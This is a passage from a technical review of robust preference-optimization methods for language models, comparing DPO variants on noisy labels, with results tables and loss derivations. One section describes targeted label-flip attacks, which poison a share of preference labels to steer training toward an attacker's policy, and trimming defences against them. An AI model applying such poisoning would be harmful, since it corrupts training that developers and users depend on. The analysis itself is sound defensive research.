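In their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt, scored them with ArmoRM, and trained on the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest as rejected. They tested the models on six public benchmarks: IFEval for instruction following, BBH and MUSR for reasoning, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for graduate-level science, and MMLU for general knowledge. Scores range from 0 to 1.

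| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (2 epochs) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO (temperature 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO (radius 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO (temperature 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
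| 3B, WDPO (radius 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (temperature 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO (temperature 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO greatly improved instruction following and, for the two bigger models, mathematics. The clearest loss was on MUSR, where the 8B model scored 0.44 with DPO but 0.34 or 0.36 with KLDPO. The 1B model also lost 0.03 on MUSR and had small losses on GPQA. WDPO improved the 3B model's instruction following but lowered its mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

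The table doesn't show how the models scored before preference training, and DPO may have lowered some scores. After DPO, the 8B model scored 0.03 on mathematics, below the 0.08 of the much smaller 1B model. KLDPO might have improved the 8B model's mathematics or merely preserved it. The temperatures were also very low. At 0.005, the formula gives a comparison 7.4 times the weight of another whose loss is only 0.01 lower, so a few comparisons would dominate once the losses had spread out. Because the rest would have little influence, the policy may simply have changed less.

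### Whose preferences shifted

These benchmarks test abilities, and a model can get worse at mathematics without any change in what users want. The other two experiments change the preferences by altering the weights on a classifier's or reward model's scores. A shift from fear to anger in a formula is much simpler than the difference between two populations, who may disagree on some prompts, agree on others and ask different questions. The datasets in Mandal and colleagues' experiments also differ in their source and prompts rather than in a known population of annotators.

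Sahu and Wells's evaluation is closer to real people's preferences. They trained Llama models on ArmoRM's choices and tested them on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They scored each model by the percentage of test comparisons with a positive margin.

| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
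| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

Robustness added 1.3 to 2.5 points to DPO, which is close to the reported uncertainty, and 1.9 to 3.5 points to REBEL. Switching from DPO to REBEL without robustness added about 2 points, so the choice of base algorithm mattered roughly as much as robustness did. Robustness improved scores at both model sizes, which suggests that a worst-case objective can help when human labels replace a reward model's. But the score pools all the human annotators, so a method could improve it without helping the ones who were outvoted.

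## Objectives that discount suspected labelling errors

KLDPO gives the most weight to the comparisons that the model fits worst, which is a bad idea if the model fits them badly because their labels are wrong. Methods that are robust to wrong labels assume that there is one set of true preferences and that some labels don't match it.

The usual assumption is that mistakes are random, and that every label has the same chance $\epsilon$, called the flip rate, of being the reverse of what the annotator preferred, regardless of the prompt or annotator.

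Suppose everyone prefers A to B 90% of the time and the flip rate is 20%. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the comparisons, the same figure as in the two-group example, although here there is no minority. DPO fits a margin of 1.05, while the margin for the true preference is 2.20. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change which response DPO favours on such a prompt, but they shrink the margin, and the proportional loss is greater for stronger preferences. At a flip rate of 20%, a 60% preference keeps about 60% of its margin and a 99% preference keeps only 29%.

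### Smoothed labels

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse two ways of allowing for flips. The older one, conservative DPO (cDPO), comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. It trains on each label as if it were right with probability $1-\epsilon$ and reversed with probability $\epsilon$:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

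The gradient weight on a comparison with margin $m$ is $1-\sigma(m)-\epsilon$, which is DPO's weight minus the flip rate $\epsilon$. The weight reaches zero when the implied preference probability is $1-\epsilon$ and turns negative above that, so training shrinks an overconfident margin. With $\epsilon$ at 10%, training can raise the margin of a comparison that appears only once to at most 2.2, whereas plain DPO keeps increasing it without limit.

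This limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the flips. To see why, split the ordinary DPO loss into two terms:

$$-\log\sigma(m) = \log\!\big(2\cosh\tfrac{m}{2}\big) - \tfrac{m}{2}$$

Only the second term depends on which response the label favours, and random flips multiply its average by $1-2\epsilon$. cDPO multiplies it by the same factor again, so in the example it fits a preference of 64%, further from the true 90% than DPO's 74%.

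### Correcting for a known flip rate

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues propose, divides the second term by $1-2\epsilon$ instead. They write the loss as

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the true label. The dataset contains the true label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the reversed label with probability $\epsilon$. When the loss is averaged, the terms for the reversed label cancel and the terms for the true label add up to its ordinary loss. With enough data, rDPO recovers the 90% in the example exactly.

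The gradient weight is DPO's weight plus a constant, $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$. The next table gives the weights for comparisons whose DPO loss is 0.1, 0.5 or 2.0 when the flip rate $\epsilon$ is 10%.

| Method | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| cDPO | −0.005 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| rDPO | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Both corrections change every comparison's weight by the same amount, without identifying which labels are wrong. rDPO therefore increases the weight of flipped labels as well as correct ones. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that this increase helps on balance because correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

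### High and misjudged flip rates

rDPO divides its loss by $1-2\epsilon$, which approaches zero as the flip rate $\epsilon$ approaches one half. For log-linear policies, the bound on its parameter error is proportional to $1/(1-2\epsilon)$, so rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO would need with clean labels. This multiplier is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. At 50%, no correction is possible because the labels carry no information about which response was preferred.

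The loss on each comparison also becomes noisier. Its standard deviation over random flips is the size of the margin times $\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}/(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0.375 times the margin at a 10% flip rate and 2.4 times at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by $1-2\epsilon$ keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But leaving it out also shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

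A developer also has to supply the flip rate. The next table shows what rDPO learns in the example, where the true rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted preference for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | No solution | Grows without limit |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but this is still better than no correction. Overestimating it is more dangerous because the loss can have no minimum and keep falling as the margin grows. This happens with an assumed rate of 30%, because only 26% of the labels favour B, and flips at that rate would produce 30% even if everyone always preferred A.

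The same thing happens at any positive flip rate when a prompt has only one comparison. rDPO's gradient weight never drops below $\epsilon/(1-2\epsilon)$, so training keeps increasing margins that are already large, including those on flipped labels the model has memorized. The theory rules this out by bounding the parameters. In a real model, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps must prevent it instead.

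There is a third option, which Chowdhury and colleagues write down and then set aside. It is the exact likelihood of a noisy label:

$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

They object that this loss's average over flips differs from the clean DPO loss. It does, but in the example the loss is still minimized at 90%, and it can't fall below $-\log(1-\epsilon)$. The loss also reduces the influence of labels that look wrong. At a flip rate of 20%, a comparison with a DPO loss of 2.0 has a gradient weight of 0.25 instead of 0.86. The drawback is that the loss is no longer convex in the margin. Their experiments don't include it, so we can't tell how it compares with rDPO.

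Comparisons on a single pair of responses aren't enough to determine the flip rate. If 74% of the labels favour one response, the true preference for it could be 74% with no flips or 90% with 20% of the labels flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known, and they tune it in practice.

The first test of rDPO trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The correct labels in this task all follow one simple rule, that the more positive review is better, which makes random errors easier to average out.

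On Anthropic's HH dataset (HH-RLHF in the previous section), with no added flips, rDPO worked best with an assumed flip rate of 10%. With Llama-2-7B, it improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. This doesn't show that 10% of the labels are wrong, because raising $\epsilon$ also strengthens the push on every comparison, which might help for other reasons.

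### Dr. DPO and the direction of its adversary

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a method that needs no flip rate. They call it Distributionally Robustifying DPO, or Dr. DPO, and describe it as optimizing against the worst case. Their starting point, in the notation used for KLDPO, is

$$\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log\sigma(m)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P) \le \rho$$

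The quantity inside the expectation is the log-likelihood of a label, which is the negative of the loss. Maximizing it over $Q$ therefore picks the reweighting under which the model fits the data best, whereas an adversary would minimize it.

The solution follows the same steps as KLDPO's with the sign of the loss reversed. Comparison $i$ gets a weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\beta')$, and the training loss becomes

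$$\ell_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(-\ell_i/\beta')\Big)$$

The parameter $\beta'$ (beta-prime) is a temperature, separate from DPO's beta. A low value concentrates weight on the comparisons with the lowest losses, and an infinite value gives plain DPO. The next table uses the same three comparisons as before, with both temperatures at 1. The gradient shares include DPO's own weighting.

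| | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.5 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, weight | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Dr. DPO, weight | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| DPO, share of gradient | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| KLDPO, share of gradient | 1% | 9% | 89% |
| Dr. DPO, share of gradient | 19% | 54% | 26% |

The two methods weight the comparisons in opposite orders. Dr. DPO gives the most weight to the comparison the model already gets right, but the model has little left to learn from it, so the middle comparison contributes the largest share of the gradient.

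The reversal appears in Wu and colleagues' own example, which has a clean comparison with a log-likelihood of −0.1, a flipped one with −1.0, and $\beta'$ set to 0.1. Nearly all the weight goes to the clean comparison, which raises the total log-likelihood from −1.1 to −0.2. They call the new weights a worst-case distribution, although the fit has improved.

The sign also affects the main guarantee, which is supposed to show that the loss under an ideal, correctly labelled distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling error. The proof bounds the log-likelihood from above. Since the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this gives a lower bound on the loss rather than the upper bound the guarantee requires.

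In an appendix to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) note this reversal, observing that Dr. DPO computes a soft minimum of the losses, while the worst case over a KL set would have the opposite sign in the exponent. They add that a high loss may come from a correct but difficult comparison. These points don't make Dr. DPO a bad method, since optimistic reweighting is an established way to handle contaminated data. But its name and description put it in the same family as KLDPO, and a developer who chose it to protect badly fitted groups would instead give those groups less weight.

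### Why Dr. DPO needs no flip rate

At the default $\beta'$ of 1, the Dr. DPO loss is minus the logarithm of the average implied preference probability, because $\exp(-\ell)$ is the implied probability for each comparison. DPO averages the logarithms instead, so a single label with an implied probability near zero can have a huge loss. In Dr. DPO, one comparison out of $n$ can change the average probability by at most $1/n$.

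If the average implied probability on the true labels is $S$, randomly flipping labels at rate $\epsilon$ changes the expected average on the observed labels to $\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)S$. When $\epsilon$ is below one half, the same policy maximizes both averages, so Dr. DPO can target that policy without knowing $\epsilon$.

What it loses is the strength of preferences. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels on a prompt favours A, with $p$ above one half. When $\beta'$ is greater than 1, the best margin is

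$$m = \frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is KLDPO's formula with the temperature replaced by $-\beta'$, so Dr. DPO increases margins that KLDPO would reduce. When $\beta'$ is 2, a 74% majority gives an implied preference of 89%. When $\beta'$ is 1 or below, there is no finite solution, and the margin grows until something else stops it. The 26% of labels that favour B then lose all influence, whether they are labelling errors or a minority's real preferences.

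If the model can set each margin independently, Dr. DPO with $\beta'$ above 1 reaches the same solution as plain DPO with beta multiplied by $1-1/\beta'$. Plain DPO with a smaller beta is therefore a natural control for Dr. DPO, as plain DPO with a larger beta is for KLDPO.

Dr. DPO also depends on what the model learns first. As with KLDPO, all the weights are equal at the start of training, so the early steps are the same as DPO's. As the model learns the dominant pattern, the losses of comparisons that contradict it rise and their weights fall. This works well if errors are scattered and correct labels are consistent with one another, but if the errors form a pattern of their own, the method may discount the correct labels instead.

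### Accuracy with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on Anthropic HH, which has about 170,000 dialogues, using the open model Pythia-2.8B. They flipped between 0 and 40% of the training labels at random. Accuracy is the percentage of test comparisons with a positive margin.

| Method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 |
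| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 58.69 | 55.31 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every flip rate. But its accuracy falls by 7.4 points as the flip rate rises from 0 to 40%, compared with 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. It already leads DPO by 2.6 points at 0%, and the lead grows to 3.6 points at 40%. cDPO does no better than DPO, as the analysis of its loss would suggest.

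Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's lead at 0% flips to errors already present in the dataset. They cite as support the finding that rDPO works best with an assumed flip rate of 10%. Another explanation is that Dr. DPO's larger margins suit this training set-up. Wu and colleagues tested some versions of this explanation. Dr. DPO stayed ahead of DPO across a range of betas. At 40% flips, its policy was also slightly closer to the reference than DPO's (a KL divergence of 7.96 versus 8.32), so its lead doesn't come merely from moving further from the reference.

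Dr. DPO doesn't always outperform DPO when no label flips are added. *TPO* tests both methods on comparisons simulated from reward functions. When the test data matched the training data, Dr. DPO's average accuracy on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was 84.2%, compared with 88.8% for DPO. On a smaller Qwen model, Dr. DPO averaged 84.8% and DPO 86.9%. If most labels are correct, discounting the ones that fit badly may throw away useful information.

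### Win rates that rise after flipping

The second measure in the HH experiment is a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen response. The results at a temperature of 0.7 come from a separate evaluation.

| Method | 0% flipped | 40% flipped | 0% flipped, temperature 0.7 | 40% flipped, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.36 | 49.00 | 48.30 | 48.49 |
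| cDPO | 51.46 | 45.68 | 47.96 | 46.14 |
| rDPO | 52.15 | 53.54 | – | – |
| Dr. DPO | 56.67 | 61.65 | 53.62 | 56.71 |

Dr. DPO's win rate is 5 points higher with 40% of the labels randomly flipped than with none flipped, but its accuracy on human labels is more than 7 points lower. Random flips contain no information about what makes a good response, so they can't have taught the model to write better ones.

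Part of the rise may be chance, since Wu and colleagues give no error bars, but the win rate also rose in the second evaluation, and rDPO's rose slightly. Perhaps the flips weaken training that would otherwise go too far. In a separate experiment on film reviews, flipped labels slowed DPO's movement away from the reference policy. GPT-4 may also apply different criteria from the annotators, whose choices cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that learned less from the annotators could then win more of GPT-4's comparisons.

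This win rate is a poor measure of resistance to wrong labels. At a temperature of 0.7, even plain DPO appears unharmed by win rate when 40% of the labels are flipped, although its accuracy dropped from 63.6% to 55.2%. The win rates can still rank methods trained on the same labels, and Dr. DPO does well in that comparison. But its 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips can't be due entirely to ignoring bad labels.

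### Deliberate flips and trimming

An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour will choose which labels to flip rather than flip them at random. Yang and colleagues design a defence for log-linear policies against an attacker who can reverse up to $K$ of the $N$ labels in a dataset.

Let $v$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The gradient of the DPO loss on a comparison is $\beta(\sigma(m)-1)v$. Flipping the label makes it $\beta\sigma(m)v$, a change of $\beta v$ regardless of the current parameters. The length of this vector, $s = \beta\|v\|$, measures how much damage a flip could do. It is the same whichever response the label favours, so a defender can compute it before training without trusting any labels.

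Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but reduces the weight of the top $K$, with the largest reductions for the highest scores. Neither method includes a step to detect which labels an attacker changed.

For any set of at most $K$ flips, the gradient of Trim-K differs from that of DPO on the full clean dataset by at most

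$$B + \frac{K}{N-K}\,s_{(K+1)}$$

Here $s_{(K+1)}$ is the highest score left after trimming, and $B$ is the error from discarding comparisons whose labels may have been correct. If training stays in a bounded region where the loss has some minimum curvature, dividing this bound by that minimum gives an upper limit on the distance between the trained parameters and those of clean DPO. The KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that distance. The guarantee holds for any number of training steps, but only if $K$ is at least the true number of flipped labels.

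The bound doesn't guarantee that trimming helps. Yang and colleagues show that $B$ is at most $\big(K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j \le K} s_{(j)}\big)/N$, where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. With no defence, the same reasoning limits the gradient error to $\sum_{j \le K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is smaller. Trimming therefore improves on the worst-case gradient bound only if the discarded comparisons resemble the rest, so that $B$ is well below its limit. They may not, because the comparisons with the highest scores are those whose responses differ most, and they can be the most informative. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods.

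### Random and targeted flips compared

To compare the defences, Yang and colleagues trained log-linear models on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a Reddit dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped by one of three attacks. The first flipped labels at random, and the second flipped those of the comparisons with the highest scores. The third, BMP-A, flipped a set of labels whose combined effect on the gradient steers training towards the attacker's preferred policy. The figures are KL divergences from the policy that DPO learns on clean labels, so lower is better.

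| Method | No flips | Random | Highest scores | Targeted (BMP-A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | ≈0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
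| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The methods in the last two rows penalize the squared distance from the reference parameters. rDPO received the true flip rate of 30%, and the trimming methods received the true $K$, or zero when there were no flips.

rDPO is the best method by far against random flips, and the worst against the targeted attack. Both results follow from its correction. At a flip rate of 30%, it multiplies the part of the loss that depends on the labels by 2.5. This exactly restores a signal that random flips have shrunk to 40% of its size. If an attacker has reversed the signal in some direction, it multiplies the reversed signal by 2.5 as well.

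Dr. DPO does badly in all three attacks, including the random one that it handled well on HH. The measure here is distance from clean DPO rather than response quality, so a policy could be different without being worse. But Dr. DPO matched clean DPO almost exactly when there were no flips, so the distance comes from the flipped labels. In the targeted attack, the flips may have been coordinated enough to set the dominant pattern. The correct labels that contradict that pattern would then have the high losses, and Dr. DPO would discount them.

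KLDPO and WDPO have nearly the same score in every column. They may resist the targeted attack because they don't learn much from the labels. Even with no flips, they end up further from clean DPO than plain DPO does with 30% random flips.

Trim-K did best against the attack it was built for, where the comparisons it removes are exactly the flipped ones. Under the BMP-A attack, only 42% of the flips were among the highest scores, and Trim-K did worse than DPO. The penalty helps much more than trimming. It takes DPO from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming then lowers this only to 0.118. In smaller experiments on three datasets with 20% targeted flips, Yang and colleagues chose how much to trim using held-out data. Without the penalty, the best amount for Trim-K was zero in eight of nine runs.

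If a policy is not log-linear, a flipped label's effect on the gradient changes during training, so the scores and guarantees do not carry over directly to a full language model.

*TPO* reports tests on a full language model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama, with accuracy measured on clean labels. rDPO again did best against random flips. In the other attack, the adversary reversed the comparisons with the largest reward-model margins. Dr. DPO did well when there were few such flips, but at higher rates the paper's own method, which penalizes large positive margins, did better than all the others. A few reversed labels on clear-cut comparisons are easy to recognize because the model has learned from many similar comparisons with correct labels, but fewer of these remain as the attacker reverses more.

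## Worst-case uncertainty about individual labels

KLDPO and WDPO let an adversary change the whole dataset. A narrower approach keeps every prompt and response fixed and lets the adversary change only the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Finding the worst case is then a separate problem for each comparison, with one unknown, and the solution is a short formula.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue for this restriction in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, which presents a method called DPO-PRO (DPO with preference robustness). They reason that developers control which prompts and responses they collect, and that more data makes this part of the dataset more reliable, but that people's judgments stay subjective and inconsistent however many labels there are.

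### The worst probability for one comparison

Let $q$ be the estimated probability that an annotator prefers the first response to the second, and let $m$ be the model's margin for the first. If the true probability is $p$, the expected DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m) = -\log\sigma(m) + (1-p)\,m$$

For a given margin this is a straight line in $p$, so the worst value lies at one end of the permitted range. DPO-PRO sets the range with the chi-squared divergence, which for a yes-or-no label gives

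$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} \;\le\; p \;\le\; q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

with both ends cut off at 0 and 1. The adversary picks the lower end if the margin is positive and the upper end if it is negative, so the chosen probability always counts against the model's current view. The result is the ordinary DPO loss plus the size of the margin multiplied by the distance from $q$ to the chosen end.

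Suppose $q$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.04. The square root is 0.08, so $p$ ranges from 0.72 to 0.88. The plain DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log 4, or 1.39. DPO-PRO trains on 0.72 whenever the margin is positive, so its loss is lowest at log(0.72/0.28), or 0.94.

If the range includes 0.5, the best margin is zero. The worst-case probability is below one half for any positive margin and above one half for any negative margin, so moving the margin toward zero reduces the worst-case loss. The next table gives the target margins when $\rho$ is 0.04.

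| Estimated preference $q$ | Range for $p$ | DPO margin | DPO-PRO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 2.20 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 to 1 | 4.60 | 3.48 |
| 1 | 1 only | No limit | No limit |

KLDPO shrinks every margin by the same factor if the model can set each one independently, while DPO-PRO shrinks the margins of contested pairs proportionally more. In the two-group example, where 74% of the labels favour A, this radius lowers the margin from 1.05 to 0.63 and group 2's loss from 1.242 to 0.993. With a radius of 0.3, DPO-PRO brings the margin to zero, as GR-DPO does, but it does so because the pair is contested and needs no group labels.

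### Where the probabilities come from

The range shrinks to a single point when $q$ is 0 or 1, as the last row of the table shows. The chi-squared formula would divide by zero there, so *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, a workshop version of the same work, writes the constraint as $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$. If each pair has only one recorded choice, $q$ is always 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is identical to plain DPO.

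The method therefore needs soft labels, which are probabilities rather than single choices. Developers can get them by averaging the votes of several annotators or by using another language model as a judge. They can query the judge repeatedly, ask it for a numerical score, or read the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdicts. They can also use scores from a reward model, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into preference probabilities.

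For datasets with only one choice per comparison, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* suggests replacing each label of 1 with $1-\epsilon$ and each label of 0 with $\epsilon$. On comparisons the model already fits, this is cDPO with an assumed flip rate higher than $\epsilon$. For example, the effective rate is 9.4% when $\epsilon$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.04.

The width of the range has the same form as the standard error of an average of $n$ independent votes, $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. A radius of 0.04 allows for one standard error with 25 votes, and a radius of 0.1 allows for one with 10 votes. But DPO-PRO applies the same radius to a pair with three votes as to a pair with thirty. It also treats a 3–0 vote as certain and can't allow for a judge that is consistently wrong.

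*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) also takes the worst case over a set of plausible label distributions for each comparison, but it sizes the sets by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to make the sets contain the true answer at a chosen rate.

### Results with diluted labels

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with several responses to each. A reward model supplied the true preference probabilities. To simulate noise, they mixed each probability with its reverse, at a rate of 30% for low noise and 60% for high noise. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one. The reward columns give the average score from a reward model.

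| Method | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, low | Win rate, high | Reward, no noise | Reward, low | Reward, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 913 | 695 | 500 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

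With low noise, every version of DPO-PRO did worse than plain DPO on both measures. DPO-PRO did better on both only with high noise, and that test is unusual because mixing at 60% reverses the majority preference in every pair. A true preference of 90% becomes 42%, and all the mixed probabilities lie between 40% and 60%. At a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO's range then always includes 50%, and its best policy is the reference policy. At a radius of 0.03, the same holds for any pair with a true majority below about 93%. This probably explains why the rewards at those two radii are almost identical. DPO-PRO limited the damage by learning almost nothing, so a developer who skipped preference training could have done about as well.

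The Dr. DPO row is also hard to interpret. An appendix to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* gives the formula for this baseline with a plus sign in the exponent, which makes it KLDPO's objective. If the code follows the formula, the row is mislabelled.

### Setting priorities for a health programme

The public health application comes from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that sends preventive care messages by phone to mothers in India. Health workers can also make a limited number of live calls to mothers who may be losing interest. The simulation allowed 210 calls a week for 2,100 mothers. A planning algorithm chooses whom to call, using a reward function that sets how much each mother's engagement counts. The language model writes that function from an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income mothers".

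Such a function is hard to judge by reading it, because its quality depends on who receives calls. Kim and colleagues simulated the outcomes of pairs of functions and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times per pair which outcome suited the instruction better, to get soft labels for 9,500 pairs. They scored the trained models by the reward their allocations earned under human-designed functions and by how often GPT-4o-mini picked their allocations over those from the dataset's chosen functions.

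| Method | Reward, original labels | Reward, 30% mixing | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, 30% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9 | 12.1 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2 | 14.9 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.03 | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7 | 14.4 |
| DPO-PRO, radius 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7 | 17.8 |

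DPO-PRO earned more reward than DPO at every radius, with or without mixing, but the win rates show no clear pattern. The added noise unexpectedly raised every method's reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that it acted as a regularizer on labels that were already unreliable. The arithmetic supports this, since mixing a probability with its reverse at 30% is exactly cDPO's label smoothing with a flip rate of 30%. If plain DPO trained on the mixed probabilities, the gain of 242 points in its second column is the effect of smoothing alone, compared with a gain of 332 for DPO-PRO at its best radius. Much of DPO-PRO's benefit may therefore come from fitting poor labels less closely, which simpler methods also do.

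The workshop version reports an earlier run with Llama 3 8B and a radius of 0.1. DPO-PRO's win rate was 35.3%, compared with 55.0% for DPO, on the original labels, and 63.9%, compared with 45.0%, after mixing. Reversals of that size suggest that the results depend heavily on the model or vary widely between runs.

The Decision Language Model, an older method that requires no training, still did best, with a reward of 6,073 and a win rate of 24.8%. It has Gemini 2.0 draft a function, simulate the result and revise. But it needs a large proprietary model whenever staff change their priorities, and its running time grows with the number of mothers, unlike DPO-PRO's.

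### TPO's three levels

*TPO* makes label uncertainty one part of a larger set, with a separate radius for each part. The adversary can act at three levels:

- **Group weights** may move a limited distance, in total variation, from the groups' shares of the training data. A radius of 1 with no uncertainty at the other levels would give GR-DPO, but the experiments tried radii of at most 0.2.
- **Prompts** may shift slightly in the vector representation that the model uses for text, while the responses stay the same.
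- **Labels** may reverse, each with a probability of at most $\rho$.

The choices at one level don't restrict those at another, so training can handle each level in turn. A formula gives the worst-case label probability, a gradient step finds a harmful shift in each prompt, and an exponential update like GR-DPO's raises the weights of groups with high loss. If the new weights fall outside the permitted distance, the algorithm moves them back within it before updating the policy.

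The label formula starts from a single recorded choice. If the adversary reverses it with probability $\epsilon$, the expected loss is $-\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon m$, by the same algebra as for DPO-PRO. Raising $\epsilon$ increases the loss only when the margin is positive, so the adversary uses the whole allowance $\rho$ in that case and none of it otherwise:

$$\ell_{\text{label}} = -\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0)$$

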